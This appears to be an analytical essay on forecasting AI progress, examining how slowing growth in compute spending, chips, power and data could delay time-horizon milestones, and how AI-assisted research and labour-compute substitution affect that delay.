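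The ceiling on spending keeps moving, though. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that its compute would cost about $600 billion. By July its projection up to 2030 had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month gives $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. (The two July figures may not cover the same costs.)

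Raising the spending ceiling by 43% delays the slowdown by about five months if spending grows 2.35-fold a year, and by eight months if it grows 1.7-fold a year. A modeller who learns that OpenAI has added $256 billion to its plans should therefore move the slowdown date by only months, unless the new plans also show that investors will tolerate much larger sums later.

### Why bigger projects take longer

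Companies also need time to turn money into working chips. In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long this takes a laboratory at each scale of investment.

| What the laboratory needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
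| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but nobody knows whether it would earn its cost back, so Edelman and Ho expect them to build in stages. At each stage they pay for more compute, see what the resulting product earns and decide whether to continue. Each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer before each successive decision.

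OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the lengthening lead times, Edelman and Ho get about 2035. The difference is five years over fewer than two tenfold increases because the delays accumulate. Treating each 2.2-fold increase as a round of investment that used to take a year roughly reproduces this result. Such an increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each round takes about four months longer than the last. Reaching a trillion dollars takes a little over five rounds, which together last more than nine years. By the fifth round, growth is down to about 1.4-fold a year.

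Edelman and Ho admit that the effect could be smaller, perhaps four months per tenfold increase. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge returns before a product comes out.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth of 2.2-fold was therefore too low a starting point. But Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with data-centre capacity.

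The lead-time argument applies to a laboratory's whole stock of compute. The largest training run uses only part of that stock, so it can grow faster than the stock for a while if the laboratory gives it a larger share. Edelman and Ho thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Suppose the stock grows 2.2-fold a year and the largest run starts with a tenth of it. Fivefold growth then requires the run's share to rise about 2.3-fold a year, reaching about half the stock after two years. The laboratory also needs compute to serve customers and run experiments, so it can't keep raising that share for long.

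According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On the current trend, developers reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Annual growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

### Power, chips and memory

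OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, down from threefold before. Compute grows faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

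Much of that capacity does not exist yet. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for six gigawatts, most of which are still in development, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. Broadcom, which supplies OpenAI with a custom chip, says land, power and finished buildings will determine when its chips go into use. Chips are also scarce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says supply meets only about 70% of demand, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, could also delay deliveries.

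A shortage does not prove that compute is growing more slowly, since demand may have grown faster than supply. But it makes spending a less reliable measure of compute. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so a dollar bought almost a quarter less chip time.

For a few years, the leading laboratories can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if they start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world total. Going from fourfold to threefold growth slows scaling by about a fifth on a log scale. The slowdown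 would be much larger if growth in the world total also slowed. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from roughly a trillion dollars.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, expects scaling to slow between 2028 and 2032, because by then AI will have taken a large share of the chips, electricity and technical staff that it can draw from other uses. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop then, because even flat spending would add more chips for years.

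### Smaller gains from each increase

A shortage of text could make additional compute less useful. Language models learn from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each *parameter*, or adjustable number, that the model uses. If the best results come from $r$ tokens per parameter, a training run of $C$ operations needs about

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

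tokens of text, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which saves compute but raises $r$. Nesov estimates $r$ at 240 for a model that uses one parameter in 32. The largest run he expected in 2026, at $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations, would then need 400 trillion tokens.

Developers of two recent models disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Repeating text up to about five times works nearly as well as finding new text, so these datasets could provide the equivalent of up to 200 trillion tokens. A run in 2028 with $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers could reach that total by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but Nesov doubts this would work very well.

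Developers can avoid part of the data shortage. A model that uses one parameter in eight needs only 280 trillion tokens for the 2026 run, though it gets less from the same compute. A commenter on Nesov's post also explained that more text helps even when it contains few new ideas, because a model learns a rare fact only after it appears several times in the training data, and a larger dataset repeats more of the rare facts. The shortage should therefore reduce the gains from scaling gradually.

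Developers had already found two other uses for compute, reinforcement learning and letting models think longer before answering. Both may have brought gains that are hard to repeat. 80,000 Hours, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord's analyses, attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to longer thinking. A developer pays for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model. Developers could afford to go from almost no thinking to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes on every ordinary question.

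Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning may be only a millionth as efficient, per unit of compute, as learning to predict text. The model may write hundreds of pages on a hard problem, but the only feedback is whether its final answer was right. Nesov was unsure whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. He cited an experiment in which models tried each problem many times. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when they had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

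Later evidence weakens both arguments. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours reports Epoch AI's reply that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's cost per question on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 fell from $4,500 to $11 in about a year for the same performance. Ord's figure of a millionth also relies on limited data from early reasoning models. Several researchers added that older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models thought, while newer ones often handle tasks that take people hours. If that is right, reinforcement learning did extend what models can do, and the growth of time horizons during 2026 fits this better than it fits Nesov's worry.

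None of this gives a modeller a precise figure for how quickly returns shrink. Developers scaled up text prediction until the gains tailed off, then scaled up training on human feedback, and then reasoning. The gains from any one method shrink, but overall progress slows only if developers fail to find the next method in time. A modeller can represent that risk more honestly as a yearly probability than as a fixed date.

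### The shape of the slowdown

The simplest way to model a slowdown is as a sudden halving. In Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model, compute grows at half its earlier rate from 2029, because they expected companies to struggle to keep raising investment without a superhuman coder. Human research also slows to half its earlier pace from about 2028, because the number of researchers grows more slowly. The model treats compute and algorithms as contributing equally to progress in 2024. Without help from AI, progress would therefore run at three-quarters of the 2024 pace in 2028 and at half from 2029.

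AI can make up for some of the missing human research, and they had to guess how much. Let $r$ now stand for the pace of research with AI help before the slowdown, with the 2024 pace as 1. If AI multiplies whatever people do, halving the human part leaves $r/2$. If AI's work simply adds to people's work, it leaves $r - 1/2$. Lifland and Jurkovic took the geometric mean of the two:

$$\sqrt{\frac{r}{2}\left(r - \frac{1}{2}\right)}.$$

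With no AI help, the pace falls from 1 to 0.5. If AI has doubled the pace to 2, it falls to 1.22, a loss of 39%. The loss never drops below 29%, however large $r$ becomes, which seems too high if AI does nearly all the research. Lifland replaced both schedules in May 2025. In this model, the new labour schedule moved his median four months later, and the new compute schedule moved it two months later.

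*Comments on “AI 2027”* considers even a halving too generous, because spending on research and development would still grow about 1.7-fold a year after 2028. Starting from OpenAI's $4 billion in 2024, it projects that a single company would spend $183 billion in 2028, more than all the venture capital that went into enterprise software worldwide in 2024, and $528 billion in 2030. OpenAI was losing money and investors eventually want profits, so the paper judges it much more likely that spending will fall by a factor of ten or more. Algorithmic progress could also stall. Some past gains, for example, came from storing numbers with fewer bits, and developers can't keep removing bits.

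If the critic is right, a small difference in the work remaining makes a large difference to the date. If a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 at current growth rates, it might arrive on time, but if it would take until 2028, it might not arrive until the mid-2030s. Lifland was very sceptical that scaling would slow so sharply. If AI was close to the milestone in 2027, he expected revenue to rise and investment to continue, perhaps at a slower rate. Another commenter noted that the laboratories lose money mainly because of research. If they all ran short of funds, they could cut research without losing customers to one another, and the remaining research would become affordable.

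OpenAI's finances have so far gone better than the critic expected. The critic found it implausible that the company would earn $140 billion in 2027, as AI 2027 forecast, when its own plan did not pass $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI now expects $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). But it also expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It is seeking $20 billion of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, as Denar.mk reports in *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*. OpenAI still depends on outside money, so a sharp cut remains possible.

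A gradual slowdown suits limits that tighten over several years, such as lead times or the laboratories' share of the world's chips. The modeller might let compute growth fall from fourfold to twofold a year between 2027 and 2032. If spending then levels off, better chips and rising chip production would still support growth of about 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year. Progress may also slow later than compute growth does. One commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously much slower until 2031 or 2032, because laboratories take time to learn how to use new capacity.

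An uncertain starting date suits a slowdown caused by a loss of funding or a failure to find the next method. The simulation draws a starting date for each run, and in some runs the slowdown never comes. Suppose a milestone needs an amount of compute that the old trend would deliver in four years from the start of 2027, and the growth rate is equally likely to halve at the start of 2027, 2029 or 2031. The compute then arrives in 2035, 2033 or 2031, respectively. Averaging the three growth rates first would give a gradual slowdown and a single arrival date, 2033, which would hide the four-year spread.

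The draws for when and how sharply scaling slows should depend on the rest of the simulation. Investors are more likely to keep paying in a run where AI is close to the milestone, as Lifland argued, and to stop in a run where it has disappointed them. This dependence widens the forecast, as correlated gap sizes do in the AI 2027 model.

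## Converting slower compute growth into a later date

After deciding when compute growth will slow and by how much, a modeller must work out how much later the milestone will arrive. Suppose the 50% time horizon is 16 hours and the milestone needs 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That tenfold increase requires 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at four months per doubling. If the horizon's growth rate halves straight away, each doubling takes eight months and the wait is 27 months.

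Slowdowns usually start later than that. Let the trend reach the milestone after $T$ months, which is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the months per doubling. If growth falls to a fraction $k$ of its old rate after $s$ months, the remaining $T - s$ months of progress take $(T - s)/k$ months, so

$$\text{delay} = (T - s)\left(\frac{1}{k} - 1\right).$$

Halving the growth rate of compute delays the milestone by one month for every month of progress that would have remained at the original rate when the slowdown starts, and cutting it to a third delays the milestone by two. If the trend reaches the milestone before the slowdown starts, there is no delay.

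Errors in the growth rate therefore matter much more to long-range forecasts than errors in the starting level, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon was half as long, it would take another 218 days, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

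This arithmetic applies to growth in the horizon, but forecasts of money, chips and power apply to growth in compute. A modeller needs a reason to think that halving compute growth will halve horizon growth.

### Why the horizon might follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive such a rule from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon and the compute OpenAI used for research and development both grew roughly exponentially, at nearly the same rate. The compute figures include training and experiments but not serving customers. They reconstructed these figures from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

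The model uses these symbols:

- $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- $C$ is training compute.
- $E$ is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out new methods.
- $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, measured as a multiplier on training compute, so that $AC$ is effective compute.
- $t$ is time in years.

The horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function $F$:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

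Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experiments and on how good the algorithms already are:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the return to experimenting. If it is 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of improvement. If it is lower, some of the extra experiments duplicate one another. The exponent $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. (Neither symbol has anything to do with the hazard rate or the slope of METR's success curve, which used the same letters earlier.)

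Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute grows steadily and algorithms lag behind, this ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If algorithms get too far ahead, the ratio falls and progress slows. Growth settles where the top and bottom of the ratio rise equally fast. Writing $g$ for the growth rate of each quantity on a log scale,

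$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

An estimate for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95, which means ten times the experimental compute eventually makes algorithms about nine times as good.

Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The horizon then grows at $\gamma(g_C + g_A)$. If the laboratory always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the rate of the total, $g$, and

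$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g.$$

Since $g_Y$ and $g$ were both steady from 2019 to 2025, $\gamma$ must have been steady too. That requires $F$ to be a *power law*, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, everything multiplying $g$ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

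The causal claim comes from the two equations, particularly the assumption that researchers' time, human or AI, does not limit algorithmic progress. The historical record alone could not establish the claim, because any two quantities that grow steadily keep a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other.

The rule also assumes that algorithmic progress settles at its new rate immediately. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months. If $\lambda$ is 1 and compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the half-life is about seven months, but it doubles to 14 months if compute growth halves. Algorithms would therefore keep improving faster than the rule implies for a year or more after a slowdown began, so the true delay would be somewhat shorter than the rule predicts.

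### The test on Llama and Qwen

If $F$ is a power law, plotting the horizon against training compute on log scales should give a straight line for any set of models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at every size. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but they ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

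The fit used one slope for all 30 data points and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

Part of the flattening may come from how Meta trained the Llama models. It used the same text for the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, so the larger models had less text per parameter and got less out of their compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss (error at predicting text), given the best balance of text and parameters. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope $\gamma$ of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

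They do not consider this decisive, because the data cover only two families and still show some flattening. They also note that other models of AI progress could predict a constant slope. The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can support the first equation but not the second. It provides no evidence that slower growth in experimental compute would slow the search for better algorithms, a claim that accounts for almost half of the predicted effect.

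Combined with METR's trend and estimates of training compute, the slope implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. This is close to an earlier estimate from language-model training, but the comparison is only a rough check, because the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year and many other estimates would also have fit.

### The forecasts, and why harder milestones slip further

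Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plan up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, when growth slows. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

If the old trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033. It would also delay one-week tasks at 50% reliability by two years, and one-month tasks at 80% reliability by seven years.

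Under the delay formula, a four-year delay to a milestone that the trend reaches only one or two years after the slowdown starts requires growth to fall to a third of its old rate or less. A fall to a third would take compute growth from about 3.5-fold a year to about 1.5-fold, roughly what better chips and rising chip production could support if spending stopped growing. The later dates also depend heavily on the plan's growth rate for 2029–2030, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute keeps growing at that rate after 2030. An unusually weak final year would therefore slow progress for the rest of the forecast.

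Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring longer tasks, since the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The table applies the delay formula to a 50% horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, with a slowdown after 12 months. The 80% horizon is assumed to be a fifth as long.

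| Milestone | Doublings needed | Arrival on trend | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | 1.3 | 5 months | None | None |
| 160 hours at 50% | 3.3 | 13 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 160 hours at 80% | 5.6 | 23 months | 11 months | 21 months |
| 2,000 hours at 50% | 7.0 | 28 months | 16 months | 32 months |

The same slowdown barely delays when AI can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability, but it delays this by almost a year at 80%. Forecasters are therefore unsure how much a slowdown matters if they are unsure how reliable a superhuman coder has to be.

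### If returns diminish

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, $\gamma$ falls as training compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, which raised the R² to 0.972. They then chose $\lambda/\beta$ again so that the model still matched the historical horizons.

With this change, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Each doubling of the horizon now needs a larger increase in compute than the last, so when compute growth slows in 2028, the laboratory still has to add much of the compute it needs. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main forecasts understate the delay if returns diminish and overstate it if returns increase.

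The jump from two years to seven shows how sensitive the forecast is to a slight bend in the data. The better fit is weak evidence for the bend, since a curve with an extra parameter almost always fits a set of 30 points more closely than a straight line does. Diminishing returns would also make the horizon grow more slowly even if compute kept growing at its old rate, unless something else compensated, but METR's newer estimates show the horizon growing faster.

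### If algorithms depend on more than compute

Slower compute growth would reduce horizon growth less if algorithmic progress also depended on human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model that replaces experimental compute, $E$, with $E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ is the weight on them. For OpenAI, they use a weight of 0.67 and staff growth of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

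The difference is small because training compute still raises the horizon directly and because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. The 45% figure is rough; with compute growing 3.5-fold a year, the formula gives nearer 42%. The assumed staff growth may also be too low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites growth of about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI, which would reduce the cut to about 38%. But the same investors pay for chips and researchers, and if hiring slows as much as compute growth does, the cut returns to 50%.

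*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth only somewhat, because developers would invest more in algorithms. In the main version of the Whitfill model, they can't compensate like this, since better algorithms come only from more experiments, which need compute. Tadepalli takes from Whitfill and colleagues' results that algorithms account for 46% of the horizon's growth. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would halve only the other 54%, cutting the horizon's growth by 27%.

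Going from 16 to 160 hours takes 13 months with no slowdown. If compute growth halves at the start, these assumptions give quite different times.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Cut in horizon growth | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 27 months |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 45% | 24 months |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 2.3-fold a year | 38% | 21 months |
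| Neither: algorithms keep their old pace | 27% | 18 months |

Even on the last assumption, the wait grows by five months. Unless algorithmic progress speeds up, a compute slowdown always causes a delay, and the dispute is over whether that delay is five months or 14.

A laboratory can also soften the slowdown for a while by shifting compute between training and experiments. The rule assumes that their shares are fixed. Whitfill and colleagues show that this assumption causes no error if both kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if the ratio of experimental to training compute equals $\lambda/\beta$, and they find both conditions plausible. But their diminishing-returns forecast assumes that training uses only a tenth of total compute. That makes experimental compute nine times as large as training compute, while the second condition requires the two to be almost equal.

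Suppose total compute doubles in a year while training's share rises from 10% to 20%. Training compute quadruples, and experimental compute still grows by almost 80%. With $\gamma$ at 0.45 and $\lambda/\beta$ at 0.95, the horizon grows about 2.4-fold over the year, compared with 1.8-fold if training's share had stayed constant. This faster growth is temporary because the share can't keep doubling.

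### What has changed since the forecast

The 2033 date relies on a doubling time of about seven months, but METR's newer estimate for models released since 2023 is 131 days, or just over four months. Becker said on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026 that he had been "more of a believer in seven months" and that newer results were in some way falsifying his trend line. He was not sure how much of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

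Faster horizon growth brings every milestone forward. It also shortens the delays from slower compute growth, because AI passes more milestones before the slowdown starts. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, 3.8 doublings short of a month. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027. At seven months per doubling, it would reach them in spring 2028, so even then a slowdown that starts in 2028 would barely delay this milestone.

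A slowdown can still matter for longer tasks. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings beyond Opus 4.6. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. At seven months per doubling, the slowdown moves the date from mid-2030 to early 2035. At 131 days, it moves from autumn 2028 to early 2030. The faster trend cuts the delay from nearly five years to about a year and a half. (The starting horizon is so uncertain that these dates could easily be off by several months even if the growth rates are right.)

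The acceleration also casts doubt on the rule itself, which was derived by assuming that the horizon and compute have grown in a fixed proportion. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which is about fourfold growth in compute if each dollar buys 1.4 times as much as the year before. That is only a little faster than the old trend in compute, but the horizon has been growing nearly twice as fast as before on a log scale. Unless the newer tasks exaggerate the change, something other than the amount of compute must have contributed to it.

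How to update the forecast depends on why the time horizon has been growing faster than its old seven-month doubling. If laboratories have found methods that get more from each increase in compute, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has risen. Halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, but from a faster starting pace. If the extra speed came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, it will fade whether or not compute slows, and the seven-month doubling is a better guide to later years. If it came from AI helping with research, part of it could survive a compute slowdown, and a model that keeps the two growth rates in fixed proportion is wrong.

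OpenAI has also raised its spending plans. A larger plan shortens the delay if it raises the eventual ceiling on spending. Suppose the higher ceiling postpones the slowdown by five months, and growth then falls to a third of its earlier rate. Every milestone beyond the slowdown would then arrive ten months sooner than under the old plan.

But the rule depends on how fast compute grows, not on the total. If OpenAI only brings spending forward and reaches the same level in 2030, near milestones arrive sooner, but compute grows more slowly at the end of the decade. Whitfill and colleagues' method would then extend that slower growth beyond 2030, which could delay the most distant milestones. Their web application converts any path of compute or spending into a path for the horizon, so a modeller can try both cases.

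The result depends most on the assumption that AI cannot set off a *software-only singularity*, in which better software speeds up the search for better software without more chips. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, considers proportional growth reasonable only while AI cannot accelerate progress in this way. He also allows that the trend could break in either direction. For example, another advance as large as the transformer, the design behind current language models, could steepen it.

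Tadepalli finds a self-sustaining software acceleration in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of one happening. His model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues make those shortages the only limit on algorithmic progress. His result therefore can't refute their forecast, because each model excludes the mechanism that matters most in the other.

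METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, models both a compute slowdown and AI that takes over research tasks. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. Growth in the number of researchers slows more sharply, from 100% a year to 10%. Kwa gives compute between 65% and 88% of the weight in research, compared with 33% in the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes staff. His median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032.

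Kwa follows a single compute path, so his result does not show how much the slowdown delays the milestone. Still, his model includes a marked slowdown in compute and reaches a demanding milestone within a few years. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall. He would expect a wall only if growth in compute and staff slowed and laboratories also made no breakthroughs in model design and found nothing new worth scaling up.

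## Allowing for AI that does part of the research work

AI already does part of AI research, and this reduces engineering delays more than scaling slowdowns. An AI agent can write code and fix bugs much faster than a person, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week.

Suppose a research project takes ten months, seven spent on engineering and three waiting for compute. AI that makes the engineering ten times faster cuts the seven months to 0.7. The project then takes 3.7 months, which is 2.7 times as fast. Even instant engineering would only make it 3.3 times as fast, because the three months of waiting remain. If the available compute then halves, the wait doubles to six months, the project takes 6.7 months and the speedup falls to about 1.5 times.

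Without AI, the same shortage would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 13, or by 30%. With AI, it lengthens the project from 3.7 months to 6.7, or by 81%, because AI removes most of the engineering time and the remaining project time depends mainly on compute.

The AI agents also run on chips. If the shortage halves the number of agents and the engineering becomes only five times faster, the project takes 7.4 months and the gain falls to 1.35 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) separates these uses of compute in a model of a feedback loop, where better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. AI contributes less to research when there is too little compute for experiments or for running the agents, or too few people for the tasks AI can't do. Too little training compute or data limits the AI's own abilities.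 A scaling slowdown can therefore weaken the loop by limiting compute for experiments, agents and training at the same time.

### How far labour can replace compute

The project above is rigid, since extra engineering never reduces the wait for compute. A real laboratory could use its engineers to design smaller experiments or stop bad ones early. Economists often represent this kind of flexibility with a *constant elasticity of substitution* formula:

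$$\text{research speed} = \left(aL^{\rho} + (1-a)K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is research labour and $K$ is compute, both set to 1 at the start, and $a$ is the weight on labour. The parameter $\rho$ describes how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. If $\rho$ is negative, fixed compute caps research speed, however much labour the laboratory adds. At zero there is no cap, and above zero the two substitute easily.

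With $a = 0.7$ and $\rho = -1$, the formula reproduces the ten-month project exactly. The table keeps the same weight $a$ and changes only $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Speed with tenfold labour | Same, with half the compute | Loss from halving compute, with AI | Loss without AI | Ceiling at full compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 45% | 23% | 3.3 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 32% | 20% | 20 |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 25% | 20% | 410 |
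| 0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 19% | 19% | None |

Without AI, halving compute reduces speed by about a fifth in every row, so a laboratory can learn little about $\rho$ from its experience before AI assistance. The value of $\rho$ starts to matter only after AI has multiplied the labour.

Tom Davidson discusses this problem in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Critics at Epoch AI had taken a value of about −0.4 for the substitution parameter from American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weight, that value means that unlimited labour could make AI software progress only about six times faster. Putting 70% of the weight on labour raises the ceiling to 20 times. Estimates of the parameter from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which, with equal weights, puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the current speed.

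Davidson thinks most of these ceilings are implausibly low. The economic studies compare factories whose ratio of labour to capital differs by perhaps a factor of two, but automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. The studies also look at the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers might be smarter and think faster. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

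A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though these experiments have become scarcer because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. His best guess is that $\rho$ is between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would make little difference until AI had increased research labour about 100,000-fold.

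Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research that favours the sceptics. Roughly, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check. If so, small experiments that use little compute would mostly turn up the less valuable improvements.

A commenter on Davidson's post doubted that the formula suits this question. The commenter imagined a world with today's compute but only one slow researcher, Bob. With $\rho$ at about −0.4, Bob could calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up progress only about fourfold. Real laboratories already work far more than four times as fast as Bob would. The ceiling therefore depends on whether labour or compute is scarcer at the start, which nobody has measured well.

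Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers from the behaviour of AI laboratories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more strongly a laboratory shifts towards compute as it gets cheaper, the more easily compute must replace researchers.

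The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one input can replace another, and is above 1 when they replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58 when they measured compute directly, and at −0.10 when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a laboratory could run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but with a standard error of 0.18 the second estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

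The results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second version and conclude that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they don't put much weight on either. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they scaled up each laboratory's training compute by a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that data this weak can't settle the question and that researchers should run targeted experiments instead.

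For now, a modeller has to treat $\rho$ as highly uncertain. Drawing a value for each simulation run is safer than fixing one, because the same compute slowdown delays progress more when $\rho$ is low.

### AI 2027's speed-up rule

The AI 2027 forecast used a simpler rule based on the *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this multiplier at two milestones. When AI masters the RE-Bench research tasks, they estimated that algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. When a superhuman coder arrives, Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5.

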